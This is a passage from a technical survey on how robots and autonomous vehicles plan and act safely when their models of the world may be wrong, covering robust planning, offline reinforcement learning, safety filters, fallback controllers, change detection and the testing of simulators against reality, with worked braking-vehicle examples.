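The idea of planning for the worst case the evidence allows dates back at least to 1973. The standard solution comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005).

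Suppose the driverless vehicle can see only 10 m ahead and knows only that friction lies between 0.3 and 0.9. It gains by driving faster but loses far more in a collision. At any speed the worst case is a friction of 0.3, so the vehicle can be sure of stopping within 10 m only if

$$v \;\leq\; \sqrt{2\mu g d} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 9.81 \times 10} \approx 7.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

A planner that assumed a friction coefficient of 0.7 would allow 11.7 m/s. The robust vehicle is therefore about a third slower on a dry road, but it doesn't hit the obstacle on a slippery one.

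If the set of models the evidence allows contains the true one, every policy's real return is at least as high as its worst-case return over that set. The bound therefore still holds for whichever policy the planner picks. Ordinary predictions don't give this guarantee, because picking the policy with the highest predicted return favours overestimates (the optimizer's curse).

Planners usually build the set of possible models from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a confidence region, which contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A policy's worst-case value over that region is then a lower bound on its true value with at least that probability.

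To find the policy, planners extend the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. The robust version assumes the least favourable transition for each action:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

The planner starts with any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge. The extra minimisation takes little computation for well-chosen sets. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, robust planning took about 9 seconds and ordinary planning about 5.

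### When one unknown affects many states

The robust Bellman equation minimises value over the set of possible models separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the model's error for one state and action doesn't restrict its error for any other. Real uncertainty often isn't rectangular, because a single unknown, such as friction or wind, affects many states together.

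Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s has to fly to a point 1 km away and back. A steady wind of up to 5 m/s blows along the route in an unknown direction. A headwind on the way out is a tailwind on the way back, so the trip takes at most 267 seconds. But a planner with a rectangular set lets the wind vary independently on each leg, so its worst case is a headwind both ways, which takes 400 seconds. If the battery lasts 300 seconds, the planner would reject a safe trip.

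Iyengar describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is always 1/3, but a rectangular set allows the urn to have no blue balls at the first step and 60 at the second. The worst-case chance of red is then 1/9, which no such urn could produce.

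The braking vehicle doesn't have this problem, since low friction is bad in every state. The assumption also does little damage if conditions can change between visits to the same state. Iyengar suggests that it may suit road traffic, where a driver returns to a junction only after conditions have had time to change, but not a data network that routes messages much faster than its delays change.

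Treating uncertainties as independent also removes the benefit of learning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly comes to a fork. One path leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time, which is worth 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that remembers the result of its first attempt can choose correctly from then on, which is worth 4.29. But if the set of possible models lets the two paths vary independently, the worst case is that both lead to nothing. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent has no reason to explore.

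*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that correlated uncertainty is common in practice and that the usual robust Bellman equations do not work for it. Allowing for correlation makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof shows that such a method could also determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a problem already known to be hard.

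### Training against an adversary

A robot's states are too numerous for these calculations, so developers often approximate the worst case by *adversarial training*. A second learner applies disturbances to the simulated world while the policy tries to succeed in spite of them:

1. Developers decide what the adversary may change and by how much. For example, it may lower the friction to 0.4 or push the robot with a limited force.
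2. The policy trains for a while against the current adversary.
3. The adversary then trains against the current policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's.
4. The two take turns until neither improves much.

The limits in the first step are called the uncertainty set. Averaging over simulations can neglect a rare danger, as with the vehicle that learned to brake at 7.3 m because only 1 road in 50 had a friction of 0.4. An adversary that is allowed to choose that friction will choose it in every episode. Late braking then always ends in a collision, so the policy learns to brake at 12.7 m.

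Game theory gives a reason to expect the two learners to settle. Grand-Clément proves that if the uncertainty set is rectangular, closed and convex (any mixture of two models in the set is also in it), the policy and the adversary have an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone, and the equilibrium policy solves the robust problem. However, the proof covers exact solutions with finitely many states, whereas neural networks that train in turns may cycle or stop early. If the adversary has not found the worst disturbance, the policy looks more robust than it is, so success against that adversary is weaker evidence than a true worst-case bound.

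### Pessimism about unfamiliar situations

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from recorded data because trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous. A learned model is least reliable in situations unlike those in its data, so a planner should be most cautious about plans that lead to such situations.

MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

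$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ takes the place of $\delta$ in the simulation lemma, but it bounds the model's error for one particular state and action. By the same reasoning, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough for the penalty to offset the effect of that error, so a policy's value in the penalized model is never higher than its real value.

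That lower bound leads to a guarantee for the policy $\hat\pi$ that scores best with the penalties included. Let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ that a policy $\pi$ accumulates in the model. Then

$$J_M(\hat\pi) \;\geq\; \max_\pi \left[ J_M(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \varepsilon_u(\pi) \right].$$

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. With a 10-step horizon, it falls short of a policy that encounters model errors of 0.001 at each step by at most 0.18 out of a possible 10, however inaccurate the model is elsewhere.

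At longer horizons, the theoretical penalty becomes impractically large. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so a 1% error cancels almost all the reward an agent can earn in a step. Developers usually tune $\lambda$ instead, but the guarantee no longer applies if they make it too small.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, instead classifies each pair of state and action as known or unknown. In the planner's model, any unknown pair leads to a state that gives a low reward and that the agent can never leave. The agent can then fall far short of the best policy only if that policy often reaches unknown pairs or if the model is inaccurate for pairs classified as known.

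Suppose the vehicle's recordings contain only gentle stops, at 2 m/s². A plan that relies on harder braking would lead to the bad state, so the vehicle begins to brake 25 m from the obstacle. It would stop in time even at the original friction of 0.3, although its data don't show how slippery the road is.

Both methods have to estimate where the model is wrong. The usual approach is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use the variance of the $N$ predicted next states:

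$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \hat{T}_n(s,a) - \bar{T}(s,a) \right)^2$$

COPlanner measures uncertainty as the variance of the networks' predictions $\hat{T}_n(s,a)$ around their average $\bar{T}(s,a)$. It subtracts this variance from a plan's score when generating imagined experience for training. When collecting data in the real environment, it adds the variance, which sends the agent to promising places where the model's predictions are uncertain. This improved average performance on three sets of simulated control tasks by 10% to 33%. The method needs an environment where mistakes do little harm, because it deliberately seeks out uncertainty when collecting data.

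### What caution costs, and when it fails

Iyengar measured how much reward an agent gives up by planning for the worst case, using random problems in which the agent has to decide when to stop. The planner estimated the transition probabilities from a sample and drew an uncertainty set around them. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the set. The two policies differed in only a few critical states, which explains why the robust policy gave up so little. But Iyengar called the experiments preliminary, and neither comparison used the true probabilities that generated the sample.

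More caution does not always mean fewer accidents. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trained world models on recordings of a simulated robot that moves between goals while avoiding hazards. A network predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner tried to keep that distance above a safety margin. An episode ended at the first violation.

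In the easier task, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 m cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%. The average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. The harder task had more hazards and also fragile vases to avoid. Its violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative.

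The widest margin probably did harm because it left the robot with too few acceptable plans. In the harder task, the share of steps on which the planner could find no acceptable plan nearby rose from zero to 26% as the margin grew. Each setting was tested on only 30 episodes, so each violation rate is uncertain by 10 to 17 percentage points in either direction. Even so, five of the six models that Younger trained had their lowest violation rate at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m.

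Between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had marked as too close to a hazard, so false predictions were not the immediate cause of most violations. The robot carried on because it had no better plan, and Younger names the lack of a fallback as a limitation.

The result of worst-case planning also depends heavily on which models are included in the set. If the vehicle has to allow for a friction coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.3, its top speed falls from 7.7 to 3.1 m/s. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving every transition probability its own interval can represent the statistical evidence poorly and make policies very conservative. They instead limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This rules out models that the data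 make very unlikely as a whole, even if each of their probabilities looks plausible separately.

Careful statistics cannot protect an agent from a danger that its data don't reflect. Suppose a vehicle has measured friction in 100 stops on dry roads, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.69 to 0.71, and more dry stops would narrow it. A planner that uses this interval as its uncertainty set is hardly more cautious than one that assumes 0.7, and it has no protection on a slippery road.

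Ensembles have the same weakness, because disagreement among the networks may have little to do with how wrong they all are. If every network learns from the same gentle stops, they may all predict that pressing the brake three times as hard slows the vehicle three times as fast. In an emergency stop on a slippery road, they would all be wrong, but a penalty based on disagreement would be close to zero. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn of a similar common failure in systems whose parts share training data.

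Developers can partly answer these objections, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. They can add plausible dangers to the set by hand, as with the friction of 0.3, even if the data contain none. They can also test several margins before choosing one, which would have avoided the worst setting in Younger's study.

### Averaging over plausible worlds

Some researchers reject the worst case as the target. They propose that the agent keep a probability distribution over the models that fit its evidence and maximise its average return over them:

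$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P(T \mid \text{data})} \left[ J_T(\pi) \right]$$

This is the objective of domain randomization, except that the distribution comes from the agent's evidence instead of ranges engineers choose. An agent whose policy has memory can then do better by finding out which world it is in.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to illustrate the difference between penalizing uncertainty and averaging over plausible models. The first machine pays out half the time. The agent has data only from that machine, so the models in its ensemble disagree about the second roughly ten times as much as about the first. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever. An agent that averages over the models tries the second machine and then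 settles on the better one.

Suppose ten plays are enough to tell how often the second machine pays out. If it pays out 90% of the time, the averaging agent wins about 90 of 100 plays, against 50 for the cautious agent. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the averaging agent still wins about 46. The averaging agent risks a small loss for the chance of a large gain, but the loss is small only because a bad play affects nothing beyond that play.

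To apply this to harder tasks, Ni and colleagues had to prevent overestimation without penalties. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, does so with long rollouts. Most offline methods simulate only a few steps and then add a learned estimate of all later reward. Much of the overestimation arises in that estimate, which has a weight of $\gamma^H$ after $H$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 95% after 5 steps but under 1% after 500. But long rollouts accumulate model errors, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold. Its rollouts typically last 64 to 512 steps.

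NEUBAY performed about as well overall as leading conservative algorithms on 33 datasets from two standard collections, D4RL and NeoRL, and it set new best results on 7 of them. On the realistic tasks, it did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of situations. Versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated badly.

These results show that an agent can learn well from recordings without explicit pessimism. They are weaker evidence about safety, since the benchmarks score average return and an algorithm can raise its average while making rare disasters more likely. NEUBAY also depends on disagreement among an ensemble of networks to decide how long to rely on its model, so it can fail when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

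The case for averaging is strongest when the agent can recover from its mistakes. A vehicle that brakes too late on a slippery road cannot go back and brake earlier. Averaging can still protect the vehicle if the probabilities and the penalty for a collision are right. In the example with 1 slippery road in 50, the penalty was 100 points and the average-case policy braked too late. With a penalty above about 270 points, the average-case policy would brake at 12.7 m, as the worst-case policy does.

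Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate the probability of a rare danger. If engineers know that 2% of roads are slippery, they can set a penalty for collisions and let the agent choose the plan with the best average outcome. If they can't tell whether the figure is 2% or 0.02%, that average depends on an unknown probability. A worst-case planner doesn't need this probability, but someone still has to decide which dangers it should consider.

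### Between the average and the worst case

Economists have studied the same choice, and Iyengar credits their work as a basis for robust planning. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for a decision-maker who has a best estimate $P$ of the probabilities but does not fully trust it. An imagined opponent may replace $P$ with any other distribution $Q$, at a price that rises with the distance between them:

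$$\max_\pi \; \min_Q \; \Big[ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{return}] + \theta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger $\theta$ means more trust in the estimate $P$. When $\theta$ is very large, the penalty for changing $P$ is too high for the opponent to change it, which leaves the ordinary average. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the opponent can choose the worst outcome possible under $P$. The inner minimum equals $-\theta \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\text{return}/\theta}\big]$.

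Applied to the vehicle, with a 2% chance of a slippery road and a collision cost of 100 points, the rule gives these results:

| Trust in the estimate, $\theta$ | Chance of a slippery road that the opponent picks if the vehicle brakes late | Points lost to collision risk by braking late | Chosen braking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (average case) | 2% | 2.0 | 7.3 m |
| 100 | 5% | 3.4 | 7.3 m |
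| 50 | 13% | 6.0 | 12.7 m |
| 20 | 75% | 27.5 | 12.7 m |
| Near zero (worst case) | 100% | 100 | 12.7 m |

Braking early loses about 5.5 points on every road, so the vehicle switches to it once the loss from the risk appears greater than that. Moderate distrust of the estimate is enough to change the decision, without the planner having to treat the worst case as certain.

The rule still cannot introduce a danger to which $P$ gives zero probability, because the penalty for doing so is infinite. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues address the related case where the decision-maker has several candidate models and suspects that none is exactly right. In their rule, the opponent may use any candidate without penalty and may also depart from all of them, with a penalty that depends on the distance to the nearest one. If the candidates are simulators with friction from 0.3 to 0.9, the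 opponent could choose a friction of 0.3 without penalty, then accept a penalty to make late brake responses more common than in any of the simulators.

This approach separates doubt about which candidate model is right from doubt about whether any of them is, which a single uncertainty set mixes together. Data that fit the candidates well reveal little about whether any is right, so someone has to choose how heavily to penalize departures from them. If the penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the agent still can't account for an event that has zero probability under every candidate, however small the penalty.

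## What can an agent do when its model fails during action?

Worst-case planning protects an agent only from errors that someone planned for. But the agent can use new observations it receives while acting to limit the damage from an unexpected error, provided it still has a safe action left when they arrive.

### Planning again after every step

In *model-predictive control*, the controller predicts the results of possible action sequences over a limited period and picks the best one, but carries out only the first part of it. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) explains that the controller then measures the system's real state, restarts the model from that state and repeats the process.

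Suppose a robot is driving to a target 50 m away, and its model doesn't account for the steering pulling 2° to one side. If the robot follows a single plan all the way, it misses by 1.7 m. If it re-aims at the target every 5 m, it misses by about 0.17 m, even though its model hasn't improved.

Control theorists have worked out how much mismatch such controllers tolerate. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) proves that the system stays stable if the mismatch is below a limit that depends on the horizon. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves bounds that hold for every horizon, because a stable system limits how far errors build up. For example, if the mismatch adds 0.1 m of deviation at each step and feedback removes half of the existing deviation, the total never exceeds 0.2 m. The bounds based on the simulation lemma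 are stricter because they also cover systems that never recover from a wrong step.

Replanning does not help the braking vehicle. On the slippery road it had to start braking 17 m from the obstacle, but because of its wrong model it waited until 10 m. By the time hard braking shows that the road is slippery, the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, and replanning can only tell it to continue. It lost the chance to stop in time when it passed the 17 m mark, and at that point all its predictions were still correct.

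Some actions are obviously irreversible. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that must jump across a 25 cm gap. The robot can correct little in mid-air, so the controller has to choose a take-off that lets it land and stay upright. In simulation, a controller whose only objective was to reach the far side often got the robot across, but the robot tended to fail during or after landing.

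### Noticing that predictions are wrong

An agent can check its model during action by comparing each prediction with what happens. A single large error may be sensor noise, so a detection rule has to accumulate evidence. One common rule is the *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives its general form, which adds up the evidence for a change, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

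Suppose the vehicle asks its brakes for a deceleration of 3.9 m/s², well below the 6.9 m/s² that a friction of 0.7 allows. On the slippery road it gets only 2.9 m/s². It measures its deceleration 20 times a second, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 m/s². If $r_t$ is the predicted deceleration minus the measured one, the rule is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_t - 0.5), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

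with an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $L$. The 0.5 is half the shortfall that the vehicle is looking for. On a dry road each reading lowers the total by 0.5 on average, until it reaches zero. On the slippery road each reading raises it by 0.5 on average. A standard approximation gives these results:

| Threshold $L$ | Average braking time before a false alarm | Average delay on the slippery road |
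|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 seconds | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 47 seconds | 0.5 s |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 0.8 s |
| 10 | 2 hours | 1.0 s |

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 3 to 10 makes false alarms more than a thousand times rarer but only triples the delay. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) describes Lorden's proof that, at least for independent readings, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all rules with the same limit on false alarms.

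In this test, the vehicle is already braking as hard as the slippery road allows, so it stops within 17 m of where the test began. If it instead kept rolling at 10 m/s while waiting for an alarm, it would use up 5 m in half a second. The vehicle only has to start the test at least 17 m from the obstacle and hold the brakes long enough for the alarm. On a dry road, the test slows it by about 2 m/s every half second. Gentle braking, at 2 m/s², would still not reveal whether the road is slippery.

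A rule may also miss a mismatch because it measures the wrong thing. In an experiment in *Trivium* (2026), prediction errors suddenly became more variable. A CUSUM detector that tracked squared errors detected the change in all 20 runs, after a median of 6 episodes, but gave false alarms in 3 runs during the 150 episodes before the change. A detector that tracked the average error missed the change because the larger positive and negative errors still cancelled out.

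### Keeping every action inside a safe set

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, $h(s)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the vehicle, $h$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Let $\hat{s}'$ be the state that the model predicts after the proposed action. The filter accepts the action only if

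$$h(\hat{s}') - m \;\geq\; (1-\beta)\,h(s).$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set, and $m$ is a margin for model error. If the proposed action is not acceptable, the filter picks the closest action that is. If the real value of $h$ never falls more than $m$ below its prediction, $h$ stays at or above zero, as long as the system starts in the safe set and always has an acceptable action available.

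With $\beta = 0.2$ and a check every 0.1 s, a vehicle that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 can keep driving at 10 m/s until it is 12.3 m from the obstacle. A 1 m margin moves the first intervention to 17.3 m and keeps the vehicle at least 5 m from the obstacle.

The margin covers errors in predicting the next state, but a wrong friction value also makes $h$ wrong. Until the vehicle brakes hard, its predictions of distance and speed are correct, so no margin seems necessary. Once it brakes fully on the slippery road, $h$ falls by almost 0.6 m in the first tenth of a second, although the model predicts no drop, and the vehicle cannot brake any harder. To prevent this, the engineers would have to calculate $h$ with a friction of 0.3, which would make the filter intervene at 22 m on every road.

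Margins have helped on physical robots. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a test in which a four-legged robot crossed a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area when its filter assumed no disturbance. A filter with a margin based on 5,000 recorded steps kept it safe in four of five runs, although the recordings came from the same course.

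Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, built a filter for a humanoid that weighed 102 kg but had a mass of 96 kg in its model. They also ran simulations in which every link was 20% heavier than in the model. About half of the collisions between the robot's hands and torso still happened when the filter had no margin. Adding a margin prevented them all at suitable settings, but collisions returned at settings that made the filter's commands jitter near the limit.

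A fixed margin large enough for the worst error wastes time when the model is accurate. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a controller that starts with a large margin and reduces it only when the evidence supports a smaller one. In the simplest example, the evidence is a number that starts at 1. It grows by 5% after each step where the error stays within the smaller margin and falls by 45% after each step where the error exceeds it. The controller accepts the smaller margin when this number reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps, and each error that exceeds the smaller margin sets it back by about 12 steps. If the chance of such an error is really 10% or more at every step, the probability that the controller ever accepts the smaller margin is at most 5%.

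They tested a fuller version on a simulated robot in a maze, allowing a 30% chance per step of violating the safety condition. A violation means the robot approached the edge of the safe set too fast, not necessarily that it collided with anything.

| Margin | Time to reach the goal | Violations of the safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.2 s | 56% |
| Filter without a margin | 48.7 s | 25% |
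| Margin reduced on evidence | 51.3 s | 7% |
| Largest margin throughout | 54.4 s | 0% |

The method recovers about half of the time lost by using the largest margin. But it assumes that the engineers know one margin that is always safe and can bound how quickly the risk changes. Without such a bound, the method would allow a small margin just before an icy bend if the road had been dry for a long stretch.

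### A simple controller in reserve

In the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha's work in 2001, a complex controller runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches a state that the backup could not recover from. Engineers have since used this design in aircraft and spacecraft.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used the architecture on a rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup controller triggered a stop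 within 100 milliseconds.

They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, so the side protection depended on an assumption about the network it was supposed to guard against. When they doubled the network's speed in a simulated attack, the backup limited it and the rover still finished the course.

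The monitor should also check where the next command will lead. Nesti and colleagues point out that a single bad command could move a system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. They left this check out of another test, on a balancing pendulum, because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

A backup helps only if it doesn't share the main controller's mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant computers can still fail because of faults in their common design. If the vehicle's monitor also assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7, it will switch to full braking too late, even if the backup's code has no bugs.

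### A robot arm that plays Jenga

A filter can also avoid situations where its predictions are unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested this on a robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They trained a world model on camera images from 720 attempts, of which 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 were random movements without contact.

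Such a model can cause the filter to miss danger. In one of the simpler simulations, the model had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. Its prediction of driving there showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

The researchers therefore trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and treated strong disagreement among them as a failure itself. They used 30 further attempts to set the limit on disagreement, so that a new attempt of the same kind had at least a 90% chance of staying below it on at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will notice unfamiliar ones.

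They then replayed 50 sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, 82% of the replays failed. With the new filter, 8% failed, though it intervened more than twice as often. The tower always started in nearly the same arrangement, so the experiment provides little evidence about other towers.

In a simulated task with three blocks, the benefit was smaller. The failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the new one, but the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

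Seo and colleagues programmed the robot to halt and ask for a person if even the backup action leads to strong disagreement. It did so when they changed the scene drastically, but carried on when they changed only the colour of the target block. Halting is sensible for an arm next to a wooden tower, but it can be dangerous in other settings.

### When the safe default is unsafe

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays contributed to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025)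 describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when one car is unsure, but it works badly when many cars are unsure at once. Smith, who also wrote about the Cruise investigation, noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote service handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency responders after an earthquake or during a fire.

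The right fallback in the two driving cases depended on the surroundings, such as whether someone was under the car or how many other cars had stopped. In the Cruise collision, pulling over did harm, and staying still would have been safer. During the blackout, staying still was part of the problem, and Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. Refusing to continue is not always safe either, since a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation can endanger the patient.

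A fallback may also strain the hardware more than normal operation does. The drop in battery voltage that Aljalbout and colleagues describe grows with the load, so an emergency manoeuvre may fail even if the robot has handled gentler movements without trouble.

To fix the problem, Waymo gave its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively, instead of making them stop more often.

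### Asking a person, keeping options open and testing first

An agent cannot learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that it can make only once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without more information, an agent cannot tell which is which, and it can never recover from a wrong guess.

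In one approach, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when a state is unlike those it knows about, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both provably approach zero over time.

The proof allows for irreversible mistakes, but learning may be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps for $n = 1$, and about 4 million times as many for $n = 10$.

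An agent can also have a small average shortfall and still run a large risk of catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore scores an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Asking works only if the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations and the mentor can answer in time. A slippery road looks familiar to a vehicle that has only measured gentle braking, so it has no reason to ask. If it did ask while travelling at 10 m/s, and the answer took 5 seconds, it would travel 50 m while waiting. People may also be least available when many agents need them at once, as the blackout showed.

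The agent can also prefer actions it can undo. For example, a driver can always go slowly enough for a slippery road, though every trip then takes longer. But the agent needs a correct model to know which actions it can undo. Moving a file is usually easy to reverse, but when Gemini CLI moved files into a folder that didn't exist, it overwrote nearly all of them.

An agent can lose less by gathering information first than by always being cautious. The braking test slows the vehicle somewhat on a dry road, and braking without an obvious reason could surprise a driver behind. But when the road has good grip, the test lets the vehicle wait longer before braking fully. The best tests also make the agent safer, as braking does here. However, the vehicle will test early enough only if someone has considered that the road might be slippery.

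## How can one tell whether results in simulation will hold in reality?

Developers often run a policy in simulation to decide whether it is fit for use. The simulator can be wrong in three ways: it can predict the wrong states, rank policies in the wrong order, or give the wrong success rate. A simulator that passes a test for one of these errors can still make the other two.

### Three tests of a simulator

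To test the predicted states, engineers record a real run and replay its actions in the simulator from the same starting point. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *offline replay error* as the average squared distance between the simulated and real states over the $T$ steps of the recording:

$$E_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\| s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

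Replaying recordings in the simulator is an easy test, but it covers only the situations recorded. Gentle stops don't reveal that a road is slippery, so a vehicle that brakes too late can still pass in a simulator that reproduces those stops perfectly. A replay error can also be harmless. If the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 and the true value is 0.6, a replayed full stop leaves the simulated vehicle 1.2 m from its true position, but starting to brake 10 m from an obstacle is still safe.

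To test the ranking, researchers run several policies in the simulator and on the real robot. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores $x_i$ and their real scores $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. It does not depend on whether the success rates themselves are right, which is a question about each policy's performance gap. Two invented simulators show how far these tests can diverge:

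| Simulator | Simulated success of policies A, B, C | Real success | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90%, 80%, 70% | 60%, 50%, 40% | 1 | 30 points |
| Second | 50%, 51%, 52% | 52%, 51%, 50% | −1 | 1.3 points |

The first simulator correctly identifies the best policy but is a very poor guide to whether that policy is good enough. Relying on the second would mean choosing the worst policy, but its real success is only 2 points below that of the best.

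Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, which accounts for how serious a wrong ranking is. For each policy, it finds every other policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and takes the largest difference between their real success rates and its own. It then averages these differences over all policies. The second simulator scores 0.017, close to the ideal of zero.

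*GigaWorld-1* (2026) adds that a simulator used for testing should also preserve a policy's risk profile. Two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, and the measures above do not distinguish between a dropped spoon and an injured person.

### Robots that slid along walls

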